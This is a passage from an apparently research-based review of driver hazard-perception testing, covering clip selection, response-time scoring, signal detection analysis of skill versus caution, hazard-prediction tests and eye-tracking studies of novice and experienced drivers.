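Location also seems to do little to distinguish novices from experienced drivers. In the review by Moran and colleagues, press timing was a consistent measure across studies, but location measures were inconsistent. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that both groups can usually identify the right hazard and differ mainly in how fast they do it. Location may be more useful for testing an AI model, because the model's errors may be less like a person's and harder to guess from timing alone.

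Queensland has since changed its test. The Queensland Government's *Enrol in the car hazard perception test* describes a test with 25 short computer-generated clips. Learners show how they would react to each situation and need at least 13 correct answers.

### Deciding which clips to keep

Designers then try the clips on people and throw out those that don't work. They usually compare novices with experienced drivers, because checking scores against crashes takes thousands of drivers and many months.

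Raftery and Wundersitz describe some common cut-offs, such as requiring that at least 85% of experienced drivers find the hazard, or that they respond at least 200 milliseconds sooner than novices on average. In *Hazard perception test novice drivers*, a 2011 study, Scialfa and colleagues first removed scenes in which many viewers had not recognised the hazard. On the remaining scenes, novices were slower than experienced drivers of similar age, even after adjusting for simple reaction time. The researchers then kept the 18 scenes with the larger differences between the two groups.

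TRL tested its clips on about 450 people, divided into learners, novices with less than two years' experience and experienced drivers with at least ten. The clips contained 65 possible hazards. On the cyclist behind the van, learners averaged 1.85 points out of 5, novices 2.06 and experienced drivers 2.50. Scores rose with experience, but only the experienced group differed significantly from the others. Scores on 16 hazards separated all three groups, and scores on another 22 separated experienced drivers from the rest. TRL rejected the other 27 hazards.

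The study built two new tests from the remaining 38 clips. On one of them, learners averaged 24.4 points, novices 29.3 and experienced drivers 36.5. These gaps look larger than they would with new viewers, because the scores came from the same people whose answers had decided which clips to keep. Some clips will have separated the groups by luck and been kept for that reason. The same applies to the even larger difference that Scialfa and colleagues found with their final 18 scenes, so both results need to be checked with a new sample.

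### TRL's 2025 study of the computer-generated clips

Britain began replacing its filmed clips with computer-generated ones in 2015, but nobody validated the new versions until Helman and colleagues did so for TRL ten years later. They tested 188 people and excluded ten from the learner group who had full licences from other countries. That left 105 experienced drivers, who had held a licence for almost 22 years on average, and 73 learners, more than half of whom had never driven on a road.

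Everyone first watched the official instruction video, then 16 computer-generated clips from the official collection. The clips contained 18 hazards, and participants pressed the space bar when they noticed each hazard. Helman and colleagues used the percentage scale and averaged each person's scores over the 18 hazards.

The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and the learners 48.3, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). But the two groups noticed almost the same number of hazards. On average, 86% of experienced drivers and 84% of learners pressed inside the window. If a miss counts as zero, as in the official test, that difference accounts for only about one of the 7.3 points between the groups. The experienced drivers gained the rest by responding earlier. In a five-second window, 7.3 points is about 0.37 seconds, or five metres at 50 km/h.

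The experienced drivers were also 19 years older on average. Since reactions slow with age, this probably worked against them, which makes it more likely that they were ahead because they anticipated more. Even so, the groups overlapped a good deal. The result of a second test by Helman and colleagues, which compares ranks, implies that a randomly chosen experienced driver would beat a randomly chosen learner only about 60% of the time. One person's score is therefore a poor guide to how long that person has been driving, even though the clips can show a difference between groups.

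Tests like this usually warn participants who press too often, but these participants knew that they would get no warning. Helman and colleagues do not report how often each group pressed. If the experienced drivers pressed more often, they could have gained some points without anticipating any better.

Learners did better on two of the 18 hazards, by 45 to 32 on one and by 70 to 64 on the other. The clips are confidential, but the one with the larger gap contained several unusual things. Helman and colleagues speculate that learners recognised the combination from training materials as a sign that a hazard was coming. An AI model trained on practice clips could learn the same shortcut. The other clip showed an everyday event, and the researchers have no explanation for its result.

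A designer should therefore check each hazard separately, because a good overall result can hide items that reward the wrong thing. But dropping both hazards at once would be hasty. With samples this small, chance can easily reverse a small difference, so the everyday event should be tested again with more people. The unusual scene is the stronger candidate for replacement, especially if learners who have practised a lot do best on it.

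Practice could also distort the comparison between groups, since almost all British learners now prepare for the test, while people who qualified before late 2002 never had to. Helman and colleagues found no significant difference between experienced drivers who had qualified before 2003 and those who had qualified later. This is only weak evidence against a practice effect, because the subgroups were small and the earlier group had also been driving for longer.

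Three more hazards had both filmed and computer-generated versions, and about half of each group saw each version. People scored higher on the films. Three hazards are too few for firm conclusions, but if the pattern is general, the test became slightly harder to pass when it switched from filmed to computer-generated clips, because the pass mark stayed the same.

### Where these tests go wrong

A press before the window opens scores nothing, so an excellent driver who reacts to a very subtle cue and sees no reason to press again gets the same zero as someone who never noticed the hazard. The official advice partly deals with this by telling candidates to press when a parked car's indicator starts to flash and again when the car moves. Raftery and Wundersitz report that researchers who looked for this problem in their own tests found it had not affected the results.

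Repeated pressing causes the opposite problem, because it can earn points without skill. NFER allowed at most eight presses in a clip with one hazard and 15 in a clip with several, and gave zero to anyone who went over the limit. If someone presses eight times at even intervals in a one-minute clip with a five-second window, one of the presses will land in the window about two-thirds of the time. A press in the window earns 3 points on average, so this person would average 2 points per hazard, or 30 points over 15 hazards, well short of the British pass mark. Someone who presses only when the scene gets busy would probably do better, and those presses are hard to tell from honest ones. Even an honest viewer may press early more out of caution than skill.

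Candidates can also get better at the test itself. Raftery and Wundersitz cite a study in which Australian students who received no training still responded 0.12 seconds faster when they took a second test an hour after the first. Queensland lets people retake its test as often as they like, with no waiting period, so some may start to remember the clips. Drawing the clips for each test at random from a large collection reduces this risk.

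With a plain button press, the tester cannot tell what the viewer reacted to. Someone watching the side-road clip might press because of a cyclist on the far pavement, just as the waiting driver's turned head comes into view, and get all five points.

Some tests also show no clear advantage for experienced drivers. In *Hazard perception and driving experience among novice drivers*, Sagberg and Bjørnskau (2006) showed 31 traffic scenes to drivers who had held a licence for one, five or nine months, or for several years. Average response times fell with experience, but not significantly. Response times for some individual scenes did differ significantly in the expected direction, although with 31 scenes one or two such results could occur by chance. They concluded that hazard perception, as their test measured it, was probably only a minor reason why crash risk falls so quickly in the first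 months of driving.

That result doesn't show that experience makes no difference, because three of the four groups had been driving for less than a year and may have been too similar for the test to separate. A later Norwegian study by Sagberg (2009) compared people just starting their training with drivers aged 35 to 55, and the older group responded faster. The differences were particularly large for some hazards, which again suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of clips.

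But even carefully chosen clips can make a test that fails to separate experienced from inexperienced drivers. NFER built four tests meant to be equivalent, using clips that had all done acceptably in earlier trials. Experienced drivers scored higher on three of them. On the fourth, they averaged 51.8 points and inexperienced drivers averaged 53.2, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the clips in that test had separated the groups properly in one of the other tests, and Grayson and Sexton found no obvious explanation.

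## Asking what happens next, and separating skill from caution

Even good clips can make a poor test, perhaps because a button press depends both on when a person notices a possible hazard and on how much danger they need to see before they call it one. Suppose two people watch the side-road clip and notice the waiting driver's turned head at the same moment. One presses at once. The other thinks the car will probably stay where it is, and presses a second later when it creeps forward. The first person scores a point more, although the two differ only in caution.

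This could explain some of the advantage that experienced drivers have in response-time tests. Raftery and Wundersitz cite several studies in which people who rated a clip as less risky responded to it more slowly, and experienced drivers tended to give higher ratings than novices. But confidence can make skilled drivers look worse than they are. *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers* (Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research in which police drivers reported no more hazards than ordinary drivers, although skin measurements showed more signs of arousal in the police drivers while they watched. The police drivers may have spotted the hazards early and held off reporting them because they thought they could handle them.

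### Measuring skill and caution separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, deals with decisions based on ambiguous evidence, such as whether a blurred patch on a scan is a tumour. To apply it to driving, a tester must show viewers safe clips as well as hazardous ones and ask after each whether there was a hazard. A viewer's hit rate, H, is the share of hazardous clips they call hazardous, and their false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe clips they call hazardous.

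The theory assumes that every clip leaves an impression of danger, and that the viewer reports a hazard when the impression is stronger than some personal threshold. Impressions from safe clips vary along a bell curve. Those from hazardous clips follow the same curve, shifted upwards. Sensitivity, d′, is the size of the shift, so it measures how well the viewer tells the two kinds of clip apart. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. The formulas are

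d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the viewer cannot tell hazardous clips from safe ones. A negative c means that the viewer reports hazards readily, and a positive c means reluctantly.

Ada and Ben are two invented viewers. Ada reports a hazard in 90% of the hazardous clips and 40% of the safe ones. Ben's figures are 70% and 15%.

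| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.52 | −1.04 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

Their skill is almost equal. If Ben lowered his threshold to match Ada's, the formulas predict that he would score about 90% hits and 40% false alarms, as she does. But a test that counted only hits would put Ada 20 percentage points ahead.

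The difference between them would still matter on the road. Suppose they each pass 60 cars waiting at side roads, and two of the cars pull out. At the rates in the table, Ada would be ready for 1.8 of the two on average and Ben for 1.4. But Ada would also slow down for about 23 of the 58 cars that stay put, and Ben for about nine. Which of them drives better depends on how bad a collision would be and how much harm the slowing does, which d′ doesn't measure.

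With few safe clips, the false-alarm rate is only a rough measure. Someone who sees five safe clips can only have a rate of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. The formulas also don't work for rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust those rates slightly first.

### Whether novices lack skill or caution

Researchers disagree about which of the two improves with experience. Wallis and Horswill argued in 2007 that novices mainly need to see more danger before they respond. They doubted that traffic scenes divide cleanly into hazardous and safe, so they had driving experts rate how hazardous each scene was and used a "fuzzy" version of the theory. If a scene is 60% hazardous and a viewer's response amounts to 80%, the response counts as 0.6 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm. Novices and experienced drivers did not differ in sensitivity, but in the response-time test, untrained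 novices were more reluctant to report hazards than either experienced drivers or trained novices. People who reported hazards more readily also responded faster.

In *Late detection of hazards in traffic*, Egea-Caparrós, Romero Medina and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion by giving the same people two tasks. In the first, they watched traffic scenes and pressed the space bar when they thought there was a risk of hitting the vehicle ahead. In the second, they watched fragments of the same scenes and said whether the risk had started yet. The slowest and fastest responders in the first task had very similar sensitivity in the second, but the slowest said yes less often. Most participants were university students and the only hazard was the vehicle ahead, so the result may not apply to hazards that drivers have to know where to look for, such as a child behind a parked van.

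Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues (2016), in *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?*, found the reverse. They showed 143 people in Granada clips that stopped just before something happened or seemed about to happen. A clip counted as hazardous if the driver who filmed it had to brake or swerve, and as safe otherwise. After each clip, viewers said whether they had seen a hazard. Experienced drivers had held a licence for at least eight years, and offenders were taking a compulsory course after losing all their licence points. The values in the last two columns below come from applying the formulas to each group's average rates.

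| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced, no offences | 86% | 19% | 1.96 | −0.10 |
| Experienced offenders | 73% | 40% | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Novices, no offences | 64% | 47% | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Novice offenders | 56% | 52% | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Response bias is almost the same in all four groups, while sensitivity falls from nearly 2 to almost zero. The study's own analysis, based on individual scores, also found differences in sensitivity but none in bias. However, only five safe clips passed the checks on the test, so the false-alarm rates depend heavily on a few scenes.

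The methods may explain much of the disagreement. In the two studies that pointed to bias, people watched danger build up on the screen and decided when it was enough to respond to. In the Granada study, the clip ended before the hazard, so a viewer who had missed the precursor had little information for predicting it. Response times may therefore depend more on viewers' thresholds, and predictions from clips that stop early more on their skill. Ventsislavova and colleagues suggest that relying on the ratings of a few experts could also have distorted the 2007 results.

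Participants in the Granada study also said what they would do if they were driving. Experienced drivers chose to brake or take other evasive action more often than novices, in both safe and hazardous clips. A person can therefore drive more carefully than others through a scene without being quicker to call it hazardous.

In a test of foreseeable mistakes, classifying clips by what happened next can penalise sensible caution. If the driver with the turned head happens to stay put, the clip counts as safe and a viewer who reports a hazard makes a false alarm, even though easing off would have been sensible. To reward that judgement, a designer has to label clips by the signs they contain and reserve the safe label for scenes such as the one where the waiting driver is looking straight at the oncoming car.

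### Cutting the clip

The prediction test tries to avoid the threshold problem by changing the question. The clip stops just as the hazard begins, the screen goes black, and the viewer says what happens next. Nobody has to decide whether the event is dangerous enough to report. The method comes from Endsley's work on situation awareness, in which an experimenter interrupts a task and asks about the current and future situation. McKenna and Crick used paused clips to train drivers in the 1990s, and Jackson, Chapman and Crundall (2009) turned the idea into a test in *What happens next?*

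They stopped the clips in two ways, either cutting to a black screen or leaving the last frame visible. With the black screen, experienced drivers correctly anticipated more hazards than novices. Novices did better when the last frame stayed visible. Crundall cites a 2003 study by Vogel and colleagues in which frozen clips also failed to separate the groups. A frozen picture gives everyone time to search it. At the side road, a novice who had been watching the car in front could still find the waiting driver in the picture and work out the answer. With a black screen, only someone who was already looking towards the junction will have seen the turned head.

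When a clip cuts to black, viewers can also infer that something was about to happen, which may encourage them to name a hazard whether or not they saw one. In his 2016 experiments, Crundall therefore mixed ten clips without hazards with thirty that had them.

It is harder to decide where to cut the clip. If the side-road clip runs until the car is halfway out, everyone will get it right, but if it stops when the car is only a shape in the distance, nobody can do much better than guess. Crundall tried three end points. Ventsislavova and Crundall did the same with new clips, and their latest cut left in a few frames of the hazard. The table shows the average accuracy of all drivers.

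| Where the clip ends | Crundall | Ventsislavova and Crundall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest cut, at or just before the hazard | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Middle cut, 0.8 or 0.6 seconds earlier | 79.1% | 50.7% |
| Earliest cut, about 1.2 seconds before the latest | 56.9% | 28.6% |

Moving the cut by little more than a second reduced correct answers by between a third and three-fifths. The second set of clips was harder throughout, which Ventsislavova and Crundall attribute to how the precursors developed. The scoring probably contributed too. Crundall gave separate points for naming the hazard, locating it and saying what it would do, so a viewer could get partial credit for spotting the right pedestrian. In the later study, viewers got one point for a correct prediction and none otherwise.

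Experienced drivers did better than novices in both studies, and neither study found that the size of the gap depended on where the video was cut. In the second study, though, the gap looked smallest at the earliest cut. That study had only about ten people for each combination of experience and cut, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the cut on the gap. A cut just before the hazard, or as it begins, is safer for a test that has to distinguish between people. Earlier cuts are useful for finding out how much a viewer can do with weak evidence.

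The experienced drivers' advantage also varied between samples. In Crundall's first experiment, they scored 77.8% and novices 54.1%, a large gap for students whose average driving experience differed by less than two years. In his second, they scored 79.9% and novices 69.5%. Clip length may matter too, since novices did worse on clips averaging 44 seconds than on clips of about 24 seconds. Experienced drivers' scores barely changed, perhaps because they find it less tiring to keep watch.

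### Typed answers or four options

Typed or spoken answers show what a person expected, but someone has to mark them. In Ventsislavova and Crundall's first experiment, two people marked every answer independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. This is too slow for a licensing test with thousands of candidates, so the researchers also made a multiple-choice version. They took the three wrong options for each clip from the most common wrong answers that drivers had typed. Invented options are often implausible, which lets viewers find the right answer by elimination.

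Fifty-one people took the multiple-choice version. Learners averaged 71.7%, novices 79.3%, drivers with up to six years' experience 88.9% and those with more than six years 89.5%. Guessing inflates all of these scores. If a person knows the answer to a proportion k of the clips and picks at random among four options on the rest, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

On this assumption, the learners, who scored 71.7%, knew about 62% of the answers, and the most experienced drivers, who scored 89.5%, knew about 86%. But guesses are rarely random, because even a viewer who missed the precursor can rule out some options from the rest of the scene.

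To compare the formats directly, the researchers matched 20 people from each experiment by driving experience. Experienced drivers outscored novices in both formats, and multiple choice was slightly easier, though the difference could be chance. Ventsislavova and Crundall prefer multiple choice, partly because scores on it correlated significantly with years of driving and scores on typed answers did not. This is weak support, because the correlations were 0.51 and 0.38, and a gap of that size means very little with 20 people in each group. The practical advantages of multiple choice are a better reason to choose it.

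Another drawback of multiple choice is that it shows viewers the correct answer. A viewer who never thought of the waiting car may pick it as the most likely danger after reading "the car on the left pulls out". Typed answers are a stricter test of whether someone expected the mistake without prompting, as a driver must.

The wording of the question matters too. Most prediction tests ask what *will* happen next. In 2020, Horswill, Hill and Jackson instead asked Australian drivers to list everything that *might* happen. Experienced drivers listed more hazards, as did drivers who reported no recent crashes. Ventsislavova, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2022) point out in *An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences* that listing what might happen and predicting what will happen are different skills. A driver can fairly easily see that a car in a side road could pull out, but needs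 subtler cues to tell whether it will.

### Whether prediction scores are free of bias

Supporters of the prediction test say it measures skill separately from a person's threshold for reporting a hazard. The 2022 study tested this with 74 Israeli drivers, who watched 13 hazardous and 13 safe clips online. After each clip they said whether they had seen signs of a hazard coming, and after the hazardous ones they also chose among four predictions. Drivers who were better at telling hazardous clips from safe ones made better predictions, while their general tendency to report hazards (response bias) made no significant difference.

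That is what the supporters would expect, but the test was so hard that the result is weak evidence. Both groups reported a hazard in 43% of the hazardous clips, but novices also reported a hazard in 50% of the safe clips, and experienced drivers in 47%. Their d′ was therefore slightly below zero, and as groups they could not tell hazardous clips from safe ones. On the multiple-choice question, novices chose the right prediction no more often than chance. Experienced drivers beat chance, mainly on clips where they had reported a hazard. The question appeared only after hazardous clips, so attentive participants could have worked out whether their last answer was right by noticing whether the question followed.

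More fundamentally, prediction tests may not fully separate skill from caution. In Crundall's experiments, viewers who said that no hazard was coming scored zero on a hazardous clip. Someone who had noticed the waiting driver but thought him harmless could give that answer, so a high threshold for calling something a hazard could still lower the score. Ventsislavova and Crundall used only clips with hazards, so viewers lost no points for always expecting the worst. A prediction test reduces the effect of caution, but it still needs safe clips and should include "nothing happens" among the possible answers.

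### The same clips in both formats

The best-known comparison of the two formats is *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* (2019), led by Ventsislavova. Her team filmed ten hazards each in China, Spain and the UK, and made a response-time test and a prediction test from the same clips. About 50 drivers from each country took one test, and a separate group of similar size took the other.

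The response-time test did not distinguish experienced from inexperienced drivers in any country. British drivers were fastest, while Chinese drivers were slowest, clicked least often and rated the clips as least hazardous. In the prediction test, experienced drivers did better than inexperienced ones. The three nationalities did about equally well, though Chinese drivers again gave the lowest hazard ratings. Ventsislavova concludes that the countries differ in how much danger drivers need to see before they respond, probably because drivers who constantly meet hazards get used to them.

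The low ratings combined with normal predictions make this explanation convincing for her samples, but it may not hold everywhere. In two earlier studies by Lim and colleagues, Malaysian drivers responded more slowly than British drivers in a response-time test, which fits a difference in thresholds, but they also predicted fewer hazards in the prediction test that followed. Miller and colleagues later found that Malaysian drivers search a wider area of the road than British drivers, even on simpler roads where they don't need to. Habits like this could affect predictions as well as thresholds, so changing the test format won't necessarily make scores comparable between countries.

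Raftery and Wundersitz question the other half of the 2019 result. Many response-time tests do separate novices from experienced drivers, but nobody had checked whether this one could before using it to compare countries. Ventsislavova's doctoral thesis, *Development of a Cross-Cultural Hazard Perception Test* (2019), adds to the doubt by reporting two earlier experiments in the same project that timed British drivers' responses to hazards and found no effect of experience. The clips or scoring windows may have been poorly suited to a response-time test.

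Crundall, Van Loon and colleagues (2021) got a different result with computer animation in *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*. They made an animated drive containing ten hazards and tested 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers, half of them in a response-time version and half in a prediction version. Both versions clearly separated the learners from the experienced drivers, though according to Raftery and Wundersitz the difference was larger in the response-time version. People who played more driving video games also tended to do worse in the response-time version, but not in the prediction version. Crundall and colleagues mention this only as an aside, but we would expect it if games raise people's tolerance of danger.

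The prediction test worked in both studies, so they conflict only on the response-time test. Animation may have helped the response-time test, because designers can control exactly when each precursor appears and the hazard starts. TRL's 2025 study also found an advantage for experienced drivers on animated clips. Some hazards in the 2021 test separated the groups better in one format and some in the other, and Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that less obvious hazards may suit prediction. Prediction is still the better starting point for testing whether someone foresaw a mistake, because a person can press quickly out of caution alone.

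### Drivers trained for emergencies

The drivers Kroll and colleagues studied were experts in a stricter sense than most "experienced" drivers in these studies, because they were specially trained to drive emergency vehicles at speed, through red lights and on the wrong side of the road if necessary. The researchers filmed training runs with lights and sirens on. The hazards were largely other people's mistakes. Other road users either hadn't noticed the emergency vehicle or did something unwise while trying to get out of its way.

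The first study used a single 15-minute clip with 13 hazards. Viewers pressed a button when they saw a hazard, and the clip paused occasionally for multiple-choice questions, including what would happen next and what the viewer would do. Twenty fire service drivers answered more questions correctly than 20 ordinary drivers, but their response-time scores were not significantly higher. The second study had more participants and new clips from four English counties, and the emergency drivers did better on both measures. Drivers did just as well on clips from an unfamiliar county as on clips from their own, which suggests they used general knowledge of how people behave rather than memories of particular junctions.

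These results can't show how much of the advantage came from training. The fire service drivers in the first study were 14 years older on average than the comparison group, had been driving for 25 years rather than 11, and drove more than twice as far each year in their own cars. People who are good at spotting hazards may also be more likely to apply for such jobs. An earlier study of fire engine drivers, which Kroll and colleagues summarise, avoids some of these problems by comparing professionals with each other. Response times did not differ between novice, low-risk and high-risk drivers, but low-risk drivers made more accurate predictions than high-risk ones. So among people with advanced training, prediction may show differences in skill that response times don't.

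### How far ahead drivers can see a mistake coming

Several theories of hazard perception hold that drivers avoid collisions by predicting them several seconds in advance. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, tested this with 174 dashcam videos, each containing a collision or near-collision. They cut four 0.36-second excerpts from each video, taken two seconds before hazard onset, half a second before onset, at onset, and just before the driver in the video responded. Twenty-four licensed drivers watched the excerpts and clicked where they thought a hazard was most likely.

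Accuracy rose with every step towards the hazard, with the largest gain between two seconds and half a second before onset. The drivers' clicks also converged most in that interval, so they increasingly agreed on where the danger was. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in those 1.5 seconds.

This fits the earlier experiments with cut points, in which accuracy fell steeply when the clip ended just over a second sooner. Together, the results suggest that drivers can usually tell which person is about to make a mistake only in the last second or two before it starts. But the excerpts may have made early prediction harder than it is on the road. An excerpt of about a third of a second can't show that a car has been drifting for ten seconds, or that the driver behind it has been getting impatient. The participants were also young, averaging just under 20, and more experienced drivers might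 have made better use of early signs. Since every video contained a collision or near-collision, the study could not measure false alarms.

The result also doesn't rule out more general long-range foresight. A driver who sees a refuse truck at the end of the street can slow down ten seconds before anyone steps out from behind it. That driver knows only that someone might step out, and a prediction that someone will would usually be wrong. Anyone who claims that a person or an AI system can foresee mistakes many seconds ahead should therefore say whether they mean predicting that a mistake might happen or that it will. If a developer reports that a system flagged the right car five seconds before it pulled out, readers should also check how many cars it flagged that didn't pull out.

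## Recording where drivers look

Button presses and predictions both depend on what viewers choose to report. An eye tracker records many times a second where a person is looking, so it can show that a driver looked at a car at a side road even if the driver never pressed a button or mentioned it. Researchers have used eye trackers on drivers for more than 50 years, largely to find out whether novices look in the wrong places or too late.

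### From eye positions to scores

The eyes rest on one part of the scene for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade). Brams (2019) uses these terms in a review of how experts' gaze differs from other people's. An eye tracker records only positions and times, so researchers have to find the fixations and then work out what the person was looking at during each one.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way to record where drivers look. In a simulator, 48 drivers wore glasses that recorded their gaze 50 times a second. The software treated the eye as still if it moved at less than 100 degrees per second, and the researchers counted a still period as a fixation if it lasted at least 100 milliseconds, or about five readings. They also drew an outline, called an area of interest, around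 each pedestrian or car that mattered and moved it with the object in the video. Any fixation inside the outline counted as a look at the hazard.

Time to first fixation is how long a person takes to look at an area of interest, counted from a chosen moment such as when it comes into view. Researchers also measure how long fixations last. A long fixation often means the person is finding something hard to process, but it can also mean that the thing deserves attention. Horizontal spread of search is the standard deviation of the fixations' left-to-right positions. It is larger for someone who checks side roads and mirrors than for someone who stares straight ahead.

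The equipment limits how precise these measures can be. Lawrence and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Effects of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour*, used a webcam tracker with an estimated accuracy of half a degree to one degree. At 50 metres, one degree covers about 0.9 metres, so a tracker like this could show that someone looked at the waiting car, but not whether they looked at the driver's head or the bonnet. After ten days of training, the study's 30 novices looked less at the dashboard and more at safety-relevant areas. There was no untrained group, so familiarity with the test may explain some of the change.

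Gaze data also go missing more often than other data. Lee and colleagues had usable gaze recordings for about 86% of their trials, compared with 96% to 99% for the car's movements. When the tracker recorded no glance at a hazard, two people watched the video to check whether the driver had missed it or the tracker was slightly off.

### Two drivers at the side road

Two invented drivers, Cara and Dev, approach the side road at 50 km/h. The waiting car comes into view when they are 100 metres away. Three seconds later, at 58 metres, they are close enough to see that its driver's head is turned away. After another two seconds, when they are 31 metres away, the car starts to roll.

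Cara glances at the waiting car 0.9 seconds after it comes into view. She looks again at 3.3 and 4.6 seconds, and is still looking at it when it moves. Dev watches the vehicle in front and first looks at the waiting car at 5.4 seconds.

| Measure | Cara | Dev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fixation after the car comes into view | 0.9 s | 5.4 s |
| First fixation after the turned head becomes visible | 0.3 s | 2.4 s |
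| First fixation after the car starts to roll | 0 s (already looking) | 0.4 s |
| Fixations on the car before it rolls | 3 | 0 |
| Distance from the junction at the first look that could reveal the danger | 54 m | 25 m |

If the researchers started timing only at hazard onset, the two drivers would differ by 0.4 seconds. Timed from the precursor, they differ by 2.1 seconds, or 29 metres of road. Dev needs about 28 metres to stop and has 25, while Cara has had time to ease off. Her first glance, at 0.9 seconds, isn't evidence that she foresaw anything, because she couldn't yet see which way the driver was facing. Her second glance is better evidence, especially if she then slows down.

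Horizontal spread might not show this difference at all. If the waiting car is five metres to the side of their path, it is about 5 degrees off-centre when Cara looks from 54 metres and 11 degrees when Dev looks from 25, so Dev's late glance takes his eyes further sideways than Cara's early one. A wide search may help a driver find hazards, but its width doesn't directly measure how early the driver finds them.

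### Whether novices search too narrowly

The idea that novices search too narrow a strip of the road goes back to a 1972 study by Mourant and Rockwell. They tracked the eyes of six learners and four experienced drivers on real roads. The experienced drivers searched more widely from side to side and less widely up and down than the learners did. Ten people were too few to show much about drivers in general. Critics also pointed out that the learners had hardly driven before, so they may have been busy just controlling the car.

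In 1998, Chapman and Underwood published a much larger study. They showed films of dangerous situations to 51 novices with about three months' experience and 26 drivers with about seven years'. When a scene became dangerous, people looked at each thing for longer and searched a smaller part of the picture. Novices looked at each thing for longer than experienced drivers did, particularly at dangerous moments. In *Police drivers' visual search in hazardous situations*, Chapman, Crundall and colleagues suggest that experience helps drivers limit this narrowing of their search. A driver whose eyes are fixed on the waiting car could easily miss a cyclist on the other side of the road.

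But Chapman and Underwood found no significant difference between the groups in horizontal spread. *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?* (Robbins and Chapman, 2019) reviewed 18 studies with 638 drivers to see which results held up across studies. It counted people with up to three years' experience as novices. Thirteen studies gave enough data to combine for at least one measure. Because the studies used different units, the review expressed each difference in standard deviations. In the table below, a positive number means experienced drivers had the higher value.

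| Measure | Studies combined | 95% interval for the difference | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal spread | 8 | 0.29 to 2.05 | 0.009 |
| Length of fixations | 8 | −0.44 to 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Vertical spread | 8 | −0.68 to 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Number of fixations | 5 | −0.13 to 0.46 | 0.27 |

Experienced drivers and novices clearly differed only in horizontal spread, which is how widely they searched from side to side. The middle of the interval for this difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be large. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen experienced driver would search more widely than a randomly chosen novice about 80% of the time.

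That figure is probably too high. Another seven studies measured horizontal spread but did not report enough data for the calculation. Six of them, with 239 drivers in total, found no significant difference, and the seventh was Mourant and Rockwell's. Researchers who find no difference may be less likely to publish full figures, so leaving these studies out could easily inflate the average. Novices probably search somewhat more narrowly, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

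The result held in several checks. When Robbins and Chapman left out two studies with extreme groups, such as learners, driving instructors and police drivers, the midpoint of the interval hardly moved, although the interval became 0.01 to 2.22, with its lower end only just above zero. Removing all of the many reviewed studies that Chapman had co-written did not change the overall findings either.

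The type of test may also matter. Experienced drivers searched significantly more widely in studies on real roads or in simulators with a wide view, but not in studies where people watched a smaller screen without driving. This could be chance, because a direct comparison between the two types of study was not significant (p = 0.28). But the thesis *Driving experience and the acquisition of visual information* found a similar pattern, with differences between novices and experienced drivers on real roads but very few in its experiment with hazard perception videos. A small screen doesn't show most of the places to the side where an experienced driver might look. Crundall and Underwood tracked drivers' eyes for 20 minutes on several types of road in *Effects of experience and processing demands on visual information acquisition in drivers*, and found that the differences also depend on the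 type of road.

The average difference in fixation length was only about 7 milliseconds, and the true difference could be zero. But experienced drivers had significantly shorter fixations in the simulator and road studies, so more studies of that kind may find a reliable difference.

All four measures are averages over the whole scene, so they cannot show whether a driver looked at the waiting car or at a shop window next to it. Robbins and Chapman chose them because studies differ too much in how they define specific places in the scene for their results to be combined.

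### Looking where nothing has happened yet

Donald Fisher's group at the University of Massachusetts decided in advance where a careful driver should look, then checked whether people looked there. *Using eye movements to evaluate effects of driver age on risk perception* (2005), by Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, reports a test of 24 novices aged 16 or 17, 24 experienced drivers aged 19 to 29 and 24 aged 60 to 75. Each driver sat in a real car surrounded by screens and drove through 16 simulated risky situations.

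In one situation, a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing could have hidden someone about to step out. The researchers checked whether drivers looked past the truck's front edge as they approached and passed it. Nobody ever stepped out, and none of the other risks turned into actual hazards, because the researchers worried that actual hazards would make drivers unnaturally watchful.

An earlier version, *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (2003), describes six of the situations in detail. The table shows the four in which drivers were scored on whether they glanced at a hidden area or a pedestrian.

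| Situation | Where drivers should look | Novices | Experienced, 19–29 | Experienced, 60–75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck parked before a crossing | Past its front edge | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Truck waiting to turn left, in the next lane | Past its right edge | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Oncoming truck, while the driver turns left | Past its left edge | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| Car ahead turning right near a pedestrian | At the pedestrian | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |

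The first three situations are environmental prediction hazards because the surroundings are the only clue. On average, only 9% of novices looked at the hidden area, compared with 28% of the younger experienced drivers and 59% of the older ones. All three groups did better when the pedestrian was visible. Drivers may therefore find it harder to learn to check places that could hide people than to watch people they can already see, but the evidence is limited because only one situation had a visible pedestrian.

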